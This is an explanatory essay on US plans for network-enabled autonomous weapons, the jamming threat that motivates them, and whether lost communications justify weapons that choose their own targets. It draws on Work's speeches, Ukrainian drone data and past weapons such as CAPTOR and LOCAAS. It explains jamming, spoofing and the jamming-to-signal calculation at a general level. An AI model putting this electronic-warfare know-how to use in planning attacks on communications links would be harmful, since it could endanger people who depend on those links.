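# Network-enabled autonomous weapons and the communications-denied argument for autonomy

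## The fifth building block of the Third Offset strategy

Network-enabled autonomous weapons are missiles, bombs, drones and other weapons that exchange data with the rest of a military force and can carry out part or all of an attack without a person directing them. In 2015 the US Department of Defense made them one of five technology priorities under its Third Offset strategy. Much of the case for them rests on the forecast that China or Russia, in a war with the United States, would jam or cut the radio and satellite links between weapons and their operators. A place where an opponent has done this is called a communications-denied environment, and a weapon that waits for a person's instructions would be of little use there.

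### What the strategy was for

Robert Work, a retired Marine artillery officer, was the strategy's main advocate while he was deputy secretary of defense, from May 2014 to July 2017. In Pentagon usage, to "offset" an opponent's strength is to make up for it with better technology and better ways of organizing forces around that technology, instead of matching the opponent tank for tank. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) traces Work's use of the word to a talk by Paul Kaminski, who had played a lead role in developing stealth technology. Kaminski described two earlier offsets. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the size of the Soviet military, and from the mid-1970s it relied on advanced conventional weapons. Work presented his own plan as the third, which gave him a persuasive way to argue for it inside the Pentagon.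 It is hard to say how far the precedents support the plan, because no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested them, as Gentile and colleagues point out.

The plan was aimed at China and Russia. *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017) records the problems that Work wanted to offset. Most American combat power sits in the United States, so an opponent fighting near its own territory would start with more forces in place. Both countries had also nearly matched the United States in long-range guided weapons and the networks that direct them, and both had spent heavily on cyber, electronic and anti-satellite weapons to disable American networks. Planners call the combined effect anti-access/area denial, in which an opponent's missiles, sensors and jammers keep a force out of a region or limit its movement once it gets there. The fifth building block is mainly a response to the spending on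 cyber and electronic attack.

The name "Third Offset" fell out of use, and the bodies that Work set up to run the strategy wound down in 2017. Gentile and colleagues still find many of its ideas in the 2018 National Defense Strategy.

### Battle networks and the five blocks

A battle network consists of a force's sensors, command posts, weapons and supply systems, joined by communications. Work's usual example was British air defense in the Second World War, which he described part by part in an April 2016 speech in Brussels, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*. Radar and lookouts made up the sensor grid. Underground command posts, connected by telephone, made up the command grid, where officers decided when and where to mass their fighters against the German bombers. Spitfires, Hurricanes, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons made up the effects grid, the part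 that acts on the enemy. He added a grid for maintenance when he spoke in Washington that December, in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016).

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, told Work that artificial intelligence and autonomy were the competition the United States most needed to win. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015), a speech to the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes five building blocks for putting these technologies into the battle network. The first was learning machines, which would search large amounts of data for signs of an attack and respond to cyber attacks too fast for people to handle. The second was human-machine collaboration, in which computers help a person decide. For example, the F-35 fighter's helmet shows the pilot a processed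 picture of the aircraft's surroundings. The third was assisted human operations, which would give individual soldiers wearable electronics, displays and perhaps exoskeletons. The fourth was human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles would operate together, as the Army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone already did. The fifth was weapons that draw on the network and keep working under electronic and cyber attack.

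The sums were modest by Pentagon standards. Work told Eliason that the department had put about $25 billion into demonstrations and development over fiscal years 2016 to 2018, compared with total spending of about $600 billion a year.

### Remote-controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

Work liked to explain autonomy as delegated authority. He told the Brussels audience that a driver who switches on cruise control has delegated to the car only the authority to hold a certain speed. It is useful to think about weapons the same way, by asking which parts of an attack people have delegated to them.

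A remote-controlled weapon leaves almost all control with its operator, who watches video or a map, steers, and orders the strike over a communications link. If the link is lost, the attack stops.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks a target that a person has already selected. The crew of an aircraft or ship chooses a particular target and launches the weapon, which then flies there, corrects its course and may home in with its own sensor. It may receive updates on the way but does not necessarily need them.

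People decide to launch an autonomous weapon and set limits, such as an area and a kind of target, but the weapon selects the particular object to hit within those limits. Pentagon policy defines autonomy in much the same way, by whether a person or the weapon selected the target.

A weapon can therefore keep working without a link and still be semi-autonomous, as long as the target is where the crew expected it to be. Jamming rules out continuous remote control, but whether it also requires weapons that select their own targets is a separate question, so the adjective in Work's fifth block deserves some attention.

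### One block, several wordings

In the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript, from November 2015, the last item on Work's list was "autonomous weapons". In his December speech, Work first called this item "network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons" hardened against electronic and cyber attack, then called it autonomous weapons a few sentences later when he repeated the five components.

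Accounts of Work's speech repeat different parts of his description. Nextgov's *Pentagon wants to go all-in on automation* (2015) and *Third Offset Strategy*, a summary by MITRE, a research organization that works for the government, both use the term "semi-autonomous". *Pentagon Official Details Future Needs to Deter Threats* (Jordan, 2015) instead describes autonomous weapons that may respond to attacks "without a human giving the order", which goes further than the transcript of the speech. The machines that Work described as acting on their own were defensive ones, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where incoming rockets will land and does not intercept those heading for empty ground. He discussed these machines under learning machines, not under the fifth block.

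By September 2016 the prefix "semi" was dropped, and *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016) lists "networked-enabled autonomous weapons". In late October Work added high-speed weapons to the block, according to European Security's *Deputy Secretary*, a reprint of a Pentagon news report. These were directed energy (lasers and similar beams), electromagnetic railguns and hypersonic weapons. At Brookings in December the block was again described only as "better autonomous weapons", without the high-speed weapons.

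Work was probably using "autonomous" as shorthand rather than signaling a change of policy. He never announced such a change, and he promised human control over offensive force throughout. But the word covers two quite different weapons, so a reader who sees only one version of the list will not know which the Pentagon meant to build.

The examples in the December speech suggest the more modest kind. Work recalled that the military hardened its equipment against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion during the Cold War, and said that every weapon would now need comparable protection against cyber attack. He called the military's reliance on GPS a vulnerability, and said engineers were modifying the Small Diameter Bomb, an existing guided bomb dropped from aircraft, to work entirely without it. The modified bomb can still reach its aim point when satellite signals fail, but the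 modification does not let it choose what to hit.

### High-speed weapons and the return of the railgun

The October report doesn't explain why it places railguns and hypersonic missiles beside autonomous weapons, but Work's other remarks suggest a reason. At Brookings he called missile defense an autonomous weapon within the effects grid, and he spoke of a "salvo competition" in which each side fires many missiles and tries to shoot down the other's. The defender has very little time, so a machine has to do the aiming, and the interceptors have to be fast and cheap enough to fire in large numbers. Speed also helps the attacker, because a hypersonic missile leaves the defender less time to react.

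A railgun launches a projectile with a magnetic field instead of gunpowder, at up to 5,600 miles per hour according to Task & Purpose, or more than seven times the speed of sound. The rounds are smaller and cheaper than missiles, so a ship can carry more of them. The Pentagon's enthusiasm had already begun to shift while Work was in office. He told Eliason that the department first thought the railgun was the right way to fire a certain new projectile, then learned that an existing conventional gun could fire it.

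The Navy canceled the railgun in July 2021 after spending about $500 million. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, attributes the cancellation to short barrel life and a low rate of fire. By then, the hypervelocity projectile developed as part of the railgun program looked useful for ordinary naval guns.

The railgun has since come back, at least as a test program. *Railgun Being Fired By U.S. Navy Again After Abandoning It For Years* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in March that the Navy had carried out at least one new round of live firings. The revival was prompted by the Trump-class battleship, announced by the administration in December 2025, whose design includes a railgun. The gun's role on the ship is uncertain. FPRI's *The Trump Class Battleship* (2026) treats it as closer to a secondary system. Naval News' *GA Examining Role of Railguns on Trump-class Battleships* quotes an executive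 of General Atomics, a railgun developer, who thinks the company has probably solved the old technical problems but still needs the Navy to clarify what the gun is for. In Naval News' *General Atomics Pitches Armaments for Trump-class Battleship*, the company conceded that a railgun would not take out a ship, though it could disable many of the systems on deck.

Hypersonic missiles have gone further. The Navy and the Army are developing and fielding the same missile, and GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, notes that the Army resumed fielding after a pause and a successful test. The Navy plans to put it on Zumwalt-class destroyers in the late 2020s and on submarines in the early 2030s. These plans don't settle any question about autonomy, since people can choose a hypersonic missile's target before launch, as they can with slower missiles.

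### When a machine may decide

Work discussed lethal authority in nearly every speech, often because someone in the audience had raised it. His basic answer stayed the same, but his list of exceptions varied. In *Work*, a Pentagon news report from March 2016 (Pellerin, 2016), he rules out lethal authority for machines and allows delegation only where events move too fast for humans to react, "like cyber or electronic warfare". In Brussels a month later, he said that humans would always make decisions on lethal force, but made an exception for missile defense, since nobody can sort out sixty incoming missiles by hand. By October, in the Department of Defense's *Remarks to the Association of the U.S. Army Annual Convention*, he had a settled list of cyber attacks, electronic attacks and heavy missile salvos. The missile exception had a precedent in the Navy's Aegis air-defense system, which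 he told the Brookings audience had had an automatic option since 1986.

Every exception on the list is based on the need for speed, and most are defensive. Lost communications are not listed as a reason to delegate anything. Work held that in offensive attacks a human decides and the machine carries out the order, so if a weapon is to attack while out of contact, the human must decide before the link fails.

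At Brookings, Work gave an example of what such a decision might look like. He described the air group commander of the carrier *Lexington* briefing pilots during the fighting around Saipan in the Second World War. They were to find the Japanese fleet and attack a carrier or, if they found none, a battleship, a heavy cruiser, a destroyer or an auxiliary, in that order of preference. Work said people would tell autonomous machines exactly the same thing, and he concluded that "a human is in control" because a human designates the targets and sets the priorities.

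Work's comparison is a good one, but he conceded more by it than he acknowledged. The commander's list named only kinds of ship, so each pilot still had to judge whether the ship below was a carrier and which carrier to attack. A machine given the same list makes those judgments itself, so it is an autonomous weapon by the distinction above. A human still decides which categories of target to attack, but may be hundreds of miles away when the weapon applies that decision.

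Work considered the matter unsettled. The Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reported that he said in March 2016 that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" autonomous machines, and he told Eliason that someone should check again in 30 years. He also expected authoritarian governments to delegate more to machines, because they distrust their own soldiers' initiative. He cited the Soviet Union's plan for a fully automated strike network, which offers some support for his view but is weak evidence of what China or Russia would build today.

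### A network that may not be there

The December 2015 speech best illustrates what Work hoped to gain from connecting weapons. In its example, seven missiles fly at a group of enemy warships. One climbs high and observes how the ships defend themselves. When it detects something not in its library of known defenses, it transmits the observation over the network to a learning machine, which works out a possible response. The mission commander considers the suggestion and changes the software in the next seven missiles, which should then do better than the first seven.

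Work admitted to "a lot of skepticism" within his own department about whether anyone could perfect and protect such a network. Jamming is an obvious difficulty. If the warships block the high missile's transmission, the observation is lost with the missile, and the second salvo flies with the same software as the first. Those missiles can still attack if their designers did not make the attack depend on the update. The fifth block therefore requires a weapon that performs better with the network and adequately without it. These aims conflict, because when the link fails, the weapon loses every function that designers moved onto the network.

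Even a working link can be dangerous. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that concentrated artillery fire reached them within minutes of their transmitting by radio. In October 2016, Work summed this up for the Army as "if you emit, you die". A missile that climbs and transmits in sight of an enemy fleet faces the same kind of risk.

Later that month, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he described two schools of thought about networks under attack. One is to fight to keep them together, and the other, as USNI News quoted him, is to "train your force to operate with thin lines of communication". He said the Pentagon had to prepare for the second because "we expect the network to dissemble", presumably meaning that it would break up. A unit that loses touch with headquarters can fall back on its training and its officers' judgment, but a missile has only what its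 crew loaded before launch, perhaps a list of priorities like the one at Saipan, and what its own sensor detects on the way.

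## How jamming cuts the links that weapons depend on

Jamming disrupts a link at the receiver. A drone's antenna picks up everything that arrives on its frequency, and the receiver has to separate the operator's commands from the rest. If a jammer puts enough noise on that frequency, the receiver can no longer pick out the commands, even though the operator's radio is transmitting as well as before. The jammer's crew doesn't need to know where the operator is, as long as their signal reaches the drone.

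*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer, call sign "Secret", who compares the operator's signal to a song. The crudest way to spoil the song is to drown it out with a louder speaker. A cleverer way is to play a second rapper at the same speed, so that the listener can't follow either one. A jammer that imitates the wanted signal usually needs less power than one that transmits plain noise.

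Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. For a time, Secret's unit could send Russian drones a command to reconnect to their operators. The drones dropped the old connection, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground. A spoofer can also imitate satellite navigation signals, so that the weapon calculates a wrong position and steers by it. The false signal has to match the format of the real one, so spoofing takes more knowledge than jamming, and encryption makes it much harder.

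Jamming equipment can be cheap and easy to find. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) reports that commercial software-defined radios, which generate their signals in software, are easy to program as jammers. Some jammers transmit constantly, some sweep across channels, and some stay silent until they detect a data packet and then transmit over it. A constant jammer blocks communications most completely but uses a lot of power, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026). It is also the easiest kind for the other side to locate and attack.

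### Commands, video, satellite relay and navigation

A remotely operated weapon may depend on up to four links. The command uplink carries the operator's instructions to the weapon, and the video downlink carries the picture back. If the operator is beyond the horizon, a satellite relay can carry both. Satellite navigation, such as GPS, is a one-way broadcast that the weapon uses to calculate its position.

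Satellite navigation is generally the easiest of these to jam. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up and spread their signals over a large part of the planet, so a receiver on the ground gets roughly a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. If nothing blocks its signal, a 1-watt jammer 10 kilometers away comes in about 16,000 times stronger. Receivers can find the satellite signal beneath ordinary background noise because they know its code in advance, but a jammer that powerful cancels most or all of this advantage. Even a cheap, simple jammer can work at short range, and *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks* describes an experiment with one that cost 8 dollars on eBay.

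The command uplink is the next most exposed because its receiver is on the weapon. As the weapon flies toward the enemy, the operator's signal weakens and the jamming gets stronger. Flying higher makes this worse because it puts the drone in the line of sight of jammers over a wider area.

The receiver for the video downlink is beside the operator, farther from the enemy's jammers than the drone is and often shielded from them by hills or trees. But video needs far more data per second than steering commands do, which leaves less power for each bit. A pilot can therefore lose the picture while the drone still responds to the controls.

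An opponent can jam a satellite relay by transmitting at the satellite or at the weapon's own terminal. Jamming the satellite may disrupt many users at once. The satellite is about as far from the jammer as from the operator, so the outcome depends on power and antenna size, and a large dish on a truck has the advantage over a small one on a drone. The terminal's antenna points at the sky and picks up little from the ground, so a jammer targeting it has to be close, powerful or airborne.

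### The jamming-to-signal ratio

Engineers compare the two signals at the receiver with the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S. In free space, with nothing in the way and no reflections, it is:

J/S = (jammer power × jammer antenna gain) / (transmitter power × transmitter antenna gain) × (transmitter distance / jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured to the receiver. Gain measures how strongly an antenna concentrates power in one direction. The distances are squared because a radio signal spreads out as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts its strength to a quarter. The fuller version in *How do I calculate the effective radiated power*, from the engineering reference site RF Essentials, also includes the receiving antenna's gain toward each source and a term for losses.

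Suppose an operator 10 kilometers from a drone transmits with 1 watt, and a jammer 5 kilometers from the drone transmits with 100 watts through an antenna of equal gain. The jammer transmits 100 times as much power, and being half as far away makes its signal another 4 times stronger at the drone, so the jamming arrives 400 times stronger than the commands. On the decibel scale, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, 400 is about 26 dB. A link that can tolerate jamming up to 10 dB stronger than the commands would fail, because the jamming exceeds that limit by 16 dB.

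The result changes a great deal if either side changes one thing:

| Change to the example | J/S | In decibels | Link that tolerates 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 26 | Fails |
| Jammer 32 km away instead of 5 km | about 10 | 10 | At its limit |
| Drone's antenna suppresses the jammer by 20 dB | 4 | 6 | Works |
| Operator 1.5 km away instead of 10 km | 9 | 9.5 | Works |
| Operator transmits 50 W instead of 1 W | 8 | 9 | Works |
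| Jammer spreads its power over 100 times the link's bandwidth | 4 | 6 | Works |

Some of these remedies endanger the operator. Moving to within 1.5 kilometers of a drone over enemy lines puts the operator in much greater danger, and transmitting with 50 watts makes the operator easier to find and shell. The last row matters because a jammer's crew often don't know which channel the link is using, or the link hops between channels too quickly for them to follow. They then have to jam a wide band, and most of their power goes into frequencies the link isn't using.

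By the same calculation, the video downlink is somewhat harder to jam. If the drone also transmits with 1 watt and the jammer is 15 kilometers from the operator, J/S at the operator's receiver is about 44, a ninth of the figure at the drone. The link would still fail in free space, but a hill between the jammer and the operator could easily block enough of the jamming signal to keep the link working.

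Free-space calculations overstate a jammer's range. Counter UAV Hub's *Jammer Effectiveness Calculator*, an anonymous web tool, puts real range at 30 to 60 percent of the calculated maximum. By that rule of thumb, the 32 kilometers in the table would be about 10 to 19. The curve of the Earth is a firmer limit, because radio at these frequencies reaches a receiver only if the antennas can "see" each other, according to *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022) in the electronic warfare journal JED.

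Even very weak jammers work when they are close enough. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) describes 20 field trials of a hobbyist's software radio against a small drone, which lost its connection in 95 percent of them within 50 meters. The jammer broke the connection every time it was on, and the one exception was a flight over it while it was switched off. The drone was on the ground in some of the trials, however, and a range of 50 meters is of little use on a battlefield, except perhaps to protect a single vehicle or trench.

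A communications-denied environment therefore usually still has some working radio links. A drone at 300 meters may lose its link while another behind a ridge keeps it, and a link that fails on one frequency may work on another. Denial also changes from minute to minute. Some Russian drones turn back toward the last place where they had a stable signal, and Secret's unit exploits this by switching its jammer on and off. The drone retreats, advances and retreats again until it runs out of fuel.

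American planners have described the problem in similar terms. Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security told a conference in April 2023 that "in places, our communications are going to break and fail" (Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*). People who use this forecast to argue for autonomy can easily overlook the qualifier "in places".

### Jammers and missiles around China and Russia

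Jammers are only one part of anti-access/area denial, which also relies on long-range missiles, submarines, aircraft, air defenses and mines. Work told Eliason that anti-access/area denial might be better described as efforts to counter American power projection.

Jammers and missiles reinforce each other. By the formula, if missiles force a relay aircraft to stay 300 kilometers from the weapons it serves instead of 100, J/S at those weapons rises ninefold without any change to the jammers. The force then has to rely more on satellites, which gives the opponent more reason to attack them.

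In the Pacific, China would have the advantage of being close to home. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) places China's strategic center of gravity in the First Island Chain, the islands running from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. According to a SatNews summary (2025), the report also covers anti-satellite missiles and lasers, and jammers aimed at GPS and satellite communications.

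The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, reports that Chinese military exercises regularly include jammers against satellite communications, radars and GPS. It also reports that China may be developing jammers against the extremely-high-frequency satellite links that the U.S. military built to resist jamming. The evidence for the first claim is stronger because troops already practice with the equipment, while the second is an intelligence estimate about development. But a jammer that worked against the extremely-high-frequency links would matter most, because American commanders would turn to those links when ordinary ones failed.

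The Defense Intelligence Agency published a report on threats in space in late October 2026. *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026), a news agency's account of the report, says that China can jam an opponent's space systems from the ground and from orbit. It also says that China has more than 510 satellites for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, three times as many as in 2018. These satellites depend on radio links, as do China's guided weapons, which use its BeiDou navigation satellites. American jammers could attack these links, and heavy jamming by either side may disrupt its own forces.

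China showed a jamming vehicle at its 2025 military parade. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cyberspace Force Equipment at the 2025 Military Parade* infers that the vehicle had been upgraded because it carried extra cooling equipment, which would suit a more powerful transmitter. The vehicle's exterior is weak evidence of how well it works.

The evidence about Russia comes more from actual use. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) summarizes a study by the Secure World Foundation, which tracks weapons against satellites. The study found that Russia has ground-based jammers for GPS receivers and for the uplinks and downlinks of communications satellites, and that it has used such equipment in its current campaigns. The Space Force also cites the British military's complaint that Russia persistently jams the UK's military satellites from the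 ground.

Russia may have begun to jam GPS from space too. *Mystery GPS outages traced to Russian satellite* (Tucker, 2026) reported that occasional 10-second bursts of radio energy had knocked out antennas from Romania to Greenland. A 10-second gap would barely affect a missile that can hold its course without GPS. But a transmitter in orbit has line of sight to a whole continent, so it can reach antennas that hills and the horizon protect from jammers on the ground.

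All of this is good evidence that China and Russia intend to attack links and have the equipment to do it, but much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed. Published assessments name types of jammer but seldom give their power, range or success rate, and without those nobody can calculate J/S for a particular weapon.

### Guided munitions and piloted drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides some of the missing data, though the best-known figures are now old. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a US House subcommittee in March 2024 that the Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, had an efficiency rate of 70 percent when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent six weeks later. In May 2024, the Washington Post reported, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that the shell's success rate had fallen below 10 percent over several months and that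 Ukraine had stopped using it. The two accounts differ on how quickly the rate fell, but both put it below 10 percent by the end.

A GPS-guided shell is particularly easy to jam because it flies toward the jammers that protect its target. As the distance falls from 10 kilometers to 1, the jamming becomes a hundred times stronger while the satellite signal stays the same. A satellite-guided weapon with a better antenna, or with a second way to navigate, may fail less badly than Excalibur and lose only some of its accuracy.

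Numbers for piloted drones are harder to interpret because they don't measure jamming alone, though people sometimes quote them as if they did. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. They counted roughly one major Russian electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometers of front, usually about 7 kilometers behind the line, close to the geometry of the worked example. Their *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers by video, failed to reach their targets. Jamming was a major cause, but so were weather, faulty equipment and inexperienced pilots.

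By September 2026, 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard was using were fiber-optic, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). These drones trail a cable that no jammer can affect. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, so a force is unlikely to make that switch unless it is losing a lot of radio-controlled drones. The figure covers only one part of Ukraine's forces and doesn't measure how many drones jamming had stopped.

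Jamming can also limit drones without bringing them down, an effect that a count of lost drones doesn't include. Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps of Russian drones' flight paths before and after the unit set up a new jamming system. Afterward, the drones flew around the position, and the detour used extra fuel, which shortened their effective range.

Kyiv's defenses in December 2026 show what jamming can and can't stop. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defense technology, said that one electronic warfare "dome" over the city blocks GPS and another blocks radio control. Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design, still hit the city using autonomous guidance, "practically 'at random'", as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. Russian attacks on Kyiv and its region on December 2 killed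 at least 9 people and injured 49.

Beskrestnov, an official with a stake in the domes, made the statement in a Facebook post and gave no hit rates. If he is right, jamming took away most of the drones' precision but left them able to fly and explode. An attacker can still terrorize a city with random hits, but gains very little from such drones when the target is a particular command post or ship.

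A satellite link can also fail without any jamming. In mid-October 2026, speed restrictions affected the military package for Starlink terminals in Ukraine. Ukraine's interception rate against Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77 percent to about 74, according to Institute for the Study of War figures reported in NV's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems*. A change that small could have other causes, and the headline of Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) presents the same period as an improvement. But according to the account of the Defense Intelligence Agency's report, American restrictions on Starshield, the military version of the service, immediately reduced Ukraine's ability to target Russian forces. Both could be true, because air defense near a city can fall back on other connections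 and a drone deep behind Russian lines often can't.

American companies have had less practice dealing with jamming. In June 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit invited five of them to Alaska to fly drones and test radios against simulated jamming. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reported that most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. At first they had trouble following routes and keeping track of targets, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature. Several had improved by the end of the four days. The trial supports the view that equipment untested against jamming will perform poorly, but it provides little evidence about drones that engineers have had a year to fix.

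### From Ukraine to the Pacific

Some lessons from Ukraine should apply anywhere. GPS signals are as weak over the Taiwan Strait as over Donbas. Opponents also adapt quickly, and Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary". Excalibur lost most of its value within weeks or months, while the Pentagon often takes years to field a replacement. China has probably been studying the war too. The Jamestown Foundation noticed Chinese communications vehicles integrated with drones for the first time at the 2025 parade, and thinks China learned this from Ukraine.

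The Ukrainian percentages don't apply to a war over Taiwan. Most of the drones in those figures are cheap, carry simple radios and fly a few kilometers from their pilots, over land where troops can hide jammers in tree lines. A Taiwan war would involve missiles and aircraft that fly hundreds of kilometers, mostly over water. Jammers would have to be on ships, aircraft, satellites, islands or the Chinese coast, where there are fewer places to put them and an opponent can find them more easily. American weapons would also have better antennas and better-protected radios than a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

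In other ways, links would be harder to maintain in the Pacific. Fiber-optic cable, the most popular answer to jamming in Ukraine, can't stretch across an ocean. The distances also make satellites much more important than they are to a drone pilot in a trench, and China could try to destroy them as well as jam them. According to the Space Force, the missile that destroyed a Chinese weather satellite in 2007 has since evolved into an operational system for attacking satellites in low orbit. Destroying a satellite cuts its links permanently, while jamming cuts them only until the jammer stops transmitting.

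The horizon also matters more at sea, where it limits both the jammer and the missile's own data link. A jammer on a ship's mast 30 meters above the water has a line of sight of about 36 kilometers to a missile skimming the waves at 10 meters, and about 430 kilometers to an aircraft at 10,000 meters. A missile that stays low can therefore avoid most shipborne jamming until the last few minutes of its flight. But its direct link to the ship that launched it has the same 36-kilometer limit, so unless an aircraft or satellite relays the signal, the missile is out of contact for most of a long flight even without jamming.

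## The argument from lost communications to autonomous weapons

Many people who expect heavy jamming conclude that the United States needs autonomous weapons, but they rarely write out the steps in between. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Opponents can cut the links between weapons and the people who operate them.
2. A weapon that needs its link fails when the link fails.
3. The military still has to carry out the mission.
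4. No other arrangement would keep a human decision in the attack at an acceptable cost.
5. Therefore, some weapons must be able to act without human input.

There is good evidence that opponents can cut communications links, although jamming usually leaves some working. A weapon that needs a link fails without it, almost by definition, but many weapons, such as a cruise missile aimed at a fixed target, don't need one.

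Whether the mission has to go ahead depends on the mission. The commander of a fleet under attack may have no choice, while a commander looking for supply trucks can often try again the next day. The argument relies mostly on the claim that no other arrangement would work. This is a practical claim about engineering and tactics, so whether it is true will differ from one mission to another.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "act" could mean flying without a pilot, striking a target a person has already chosen, or choosing the target. These abilities require very different amounts of justification, but people often use evidence for one to support another.

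### Flying, finishing an attack and choosing a target

A drone needs only an autopilot and some means of navigation to keep flying after its communications link fails. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) listed flight between preset points, automatic landing and automatic return to base after a loss of communications as proven technologies that the military underused. The board also wanted onboard software that could detect a threat or a fault and plan a new route. These functions leave the decision about whom to attack to a person, so the case for them doesn't depend on the claim that no alternative would work.

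Weapons that finish an attack by themselves predate the concern about jamming. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) begins their American history with Fido, an air-dropped torpedo first used in combat in May 1943. Fido detected German submarines with underwater microphones and steered toward the sound. A radar-guided glide bomb followed in 1945, and heat-seeking missiles were first used in combat in 1958. Jamming is one more reason to build such weapons, but they would be useful even without it, because the crew can turn to another task after launch. A person has also chosen the target before the link fails, so the remaining risk is that the weapon hits something other than what that person intended.

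If a weapon chooses its own target, the loss of the link does remove a human decision, and the argument needs further premises to justify that:

- The target moves, or nobody knows where it is. Otherwise a person could have selected it before launch.
- There is no time to restore contact or bring the weapon back for instructions.
- The weapon will hit the wrong object rarely enough to be acceptable, given what else is in the area.

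A bridge or an airfield fails the first of these tests. A missile launcher that fires and drives away may pass the first two, but the third depends on whether the weapon can distinguish a launcher from a fuel truck.

In practice, finishing an attack can involve choosing a target. Work describes the CBU-105, a bomb that the United States used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A person selects a group of armored vehicles, and the bomb glides over them and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own vehicle with laser and infrared sensors. The Pentagon considers the bomb semi-autonomous because a person selected the group, even though nobody assigned a particular vehicle to each munition.

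The size of the search area greatly affects how much people can know about what is in it. Under the best conditions, one CBU-105 covers an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, a small weapon that the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could search 62 square miles, about 2,300 times as much. The crew dropping a CBU-105 can know fairly well what is underneath it, but nobody is likely to know everything that is moving in 62 square miles.

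### CAPTOR, TASM and LOCAAS

The United States has already built weapons that search for their own targets, and Work's history of them is a useful test of the argument.

It works best for CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the Navy fielded in 1979. CAPTOR sat anchored to the ocean floor, listened for Soviet submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. No opponent had to jam anything, since radio barely penetrates seawater. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2012 that the physical limits on communication at sea essentially mandate more autonomy. Nobody could say in advance which submarine would pass or when, and a mine that waited for permission would have missed it. The risk of error was also extremely low in Work's view. There were no civilian objects in the mine's part of the ocean, it ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid. (Pentagon policy leaves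 mines out of its rules on autonomous weapons, so CAPTOR doesn't officially count as one.)

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, or TASM, entered service in the early 1980s. The launching crew fired it at a particular ship, using a bearing and an estimated range. If the missile found nothing on arrival, it used radar to search the whole area that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots covers 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so that area could be large enough to contain other ships. The missile could then attack whichever ship its radar found first instead of the one the crew had chosen. The Navy retired TASM without ever using it in combat, so there is no wartime record of such mistakes.

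LOCAAS should have been the argument's strongest case on land. The military wanted it to attack ballistic missile launchers that hid, fired and moved off before aircraft could reach them. It could fly up to 70 miles and attack anything in its search area that matched a stored library of targets. It succeeded in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or for longer. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

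The Pentagon therefore had an important mission, a mobile target and a communications link it did not want to depend on, yet it chose to do without the weapon. If the error rate is unacceptable, the argument for autonomy fails, however vulnerable the link is.

That decision reflected the target recognition of its time, and better software could lead to a different one. Work expects artificial intelligence to reduce mistaken identifications, and he points out that people make many of them too. In one analysis of the war in Afghanistan, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused, and human operators made most of those errors. This is a fair reason not to assume that a person always chooses better. But those operators were fighting insurgents among civilians, and we can't infer from their record how well a machine would do at the same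 task.

### Two versions from the Defense Science Board

The Defense Science Board warned in 2012 that drones with little autonomy were "extremely vulnerable" because they depended on satellite and line-of-sight connections. It also wrote that American experience with drones came from places where nobody seriously contested the air. Besides jamming the connections, an opponent could outbid the United States for the commercial satellite capacity that its drones used.

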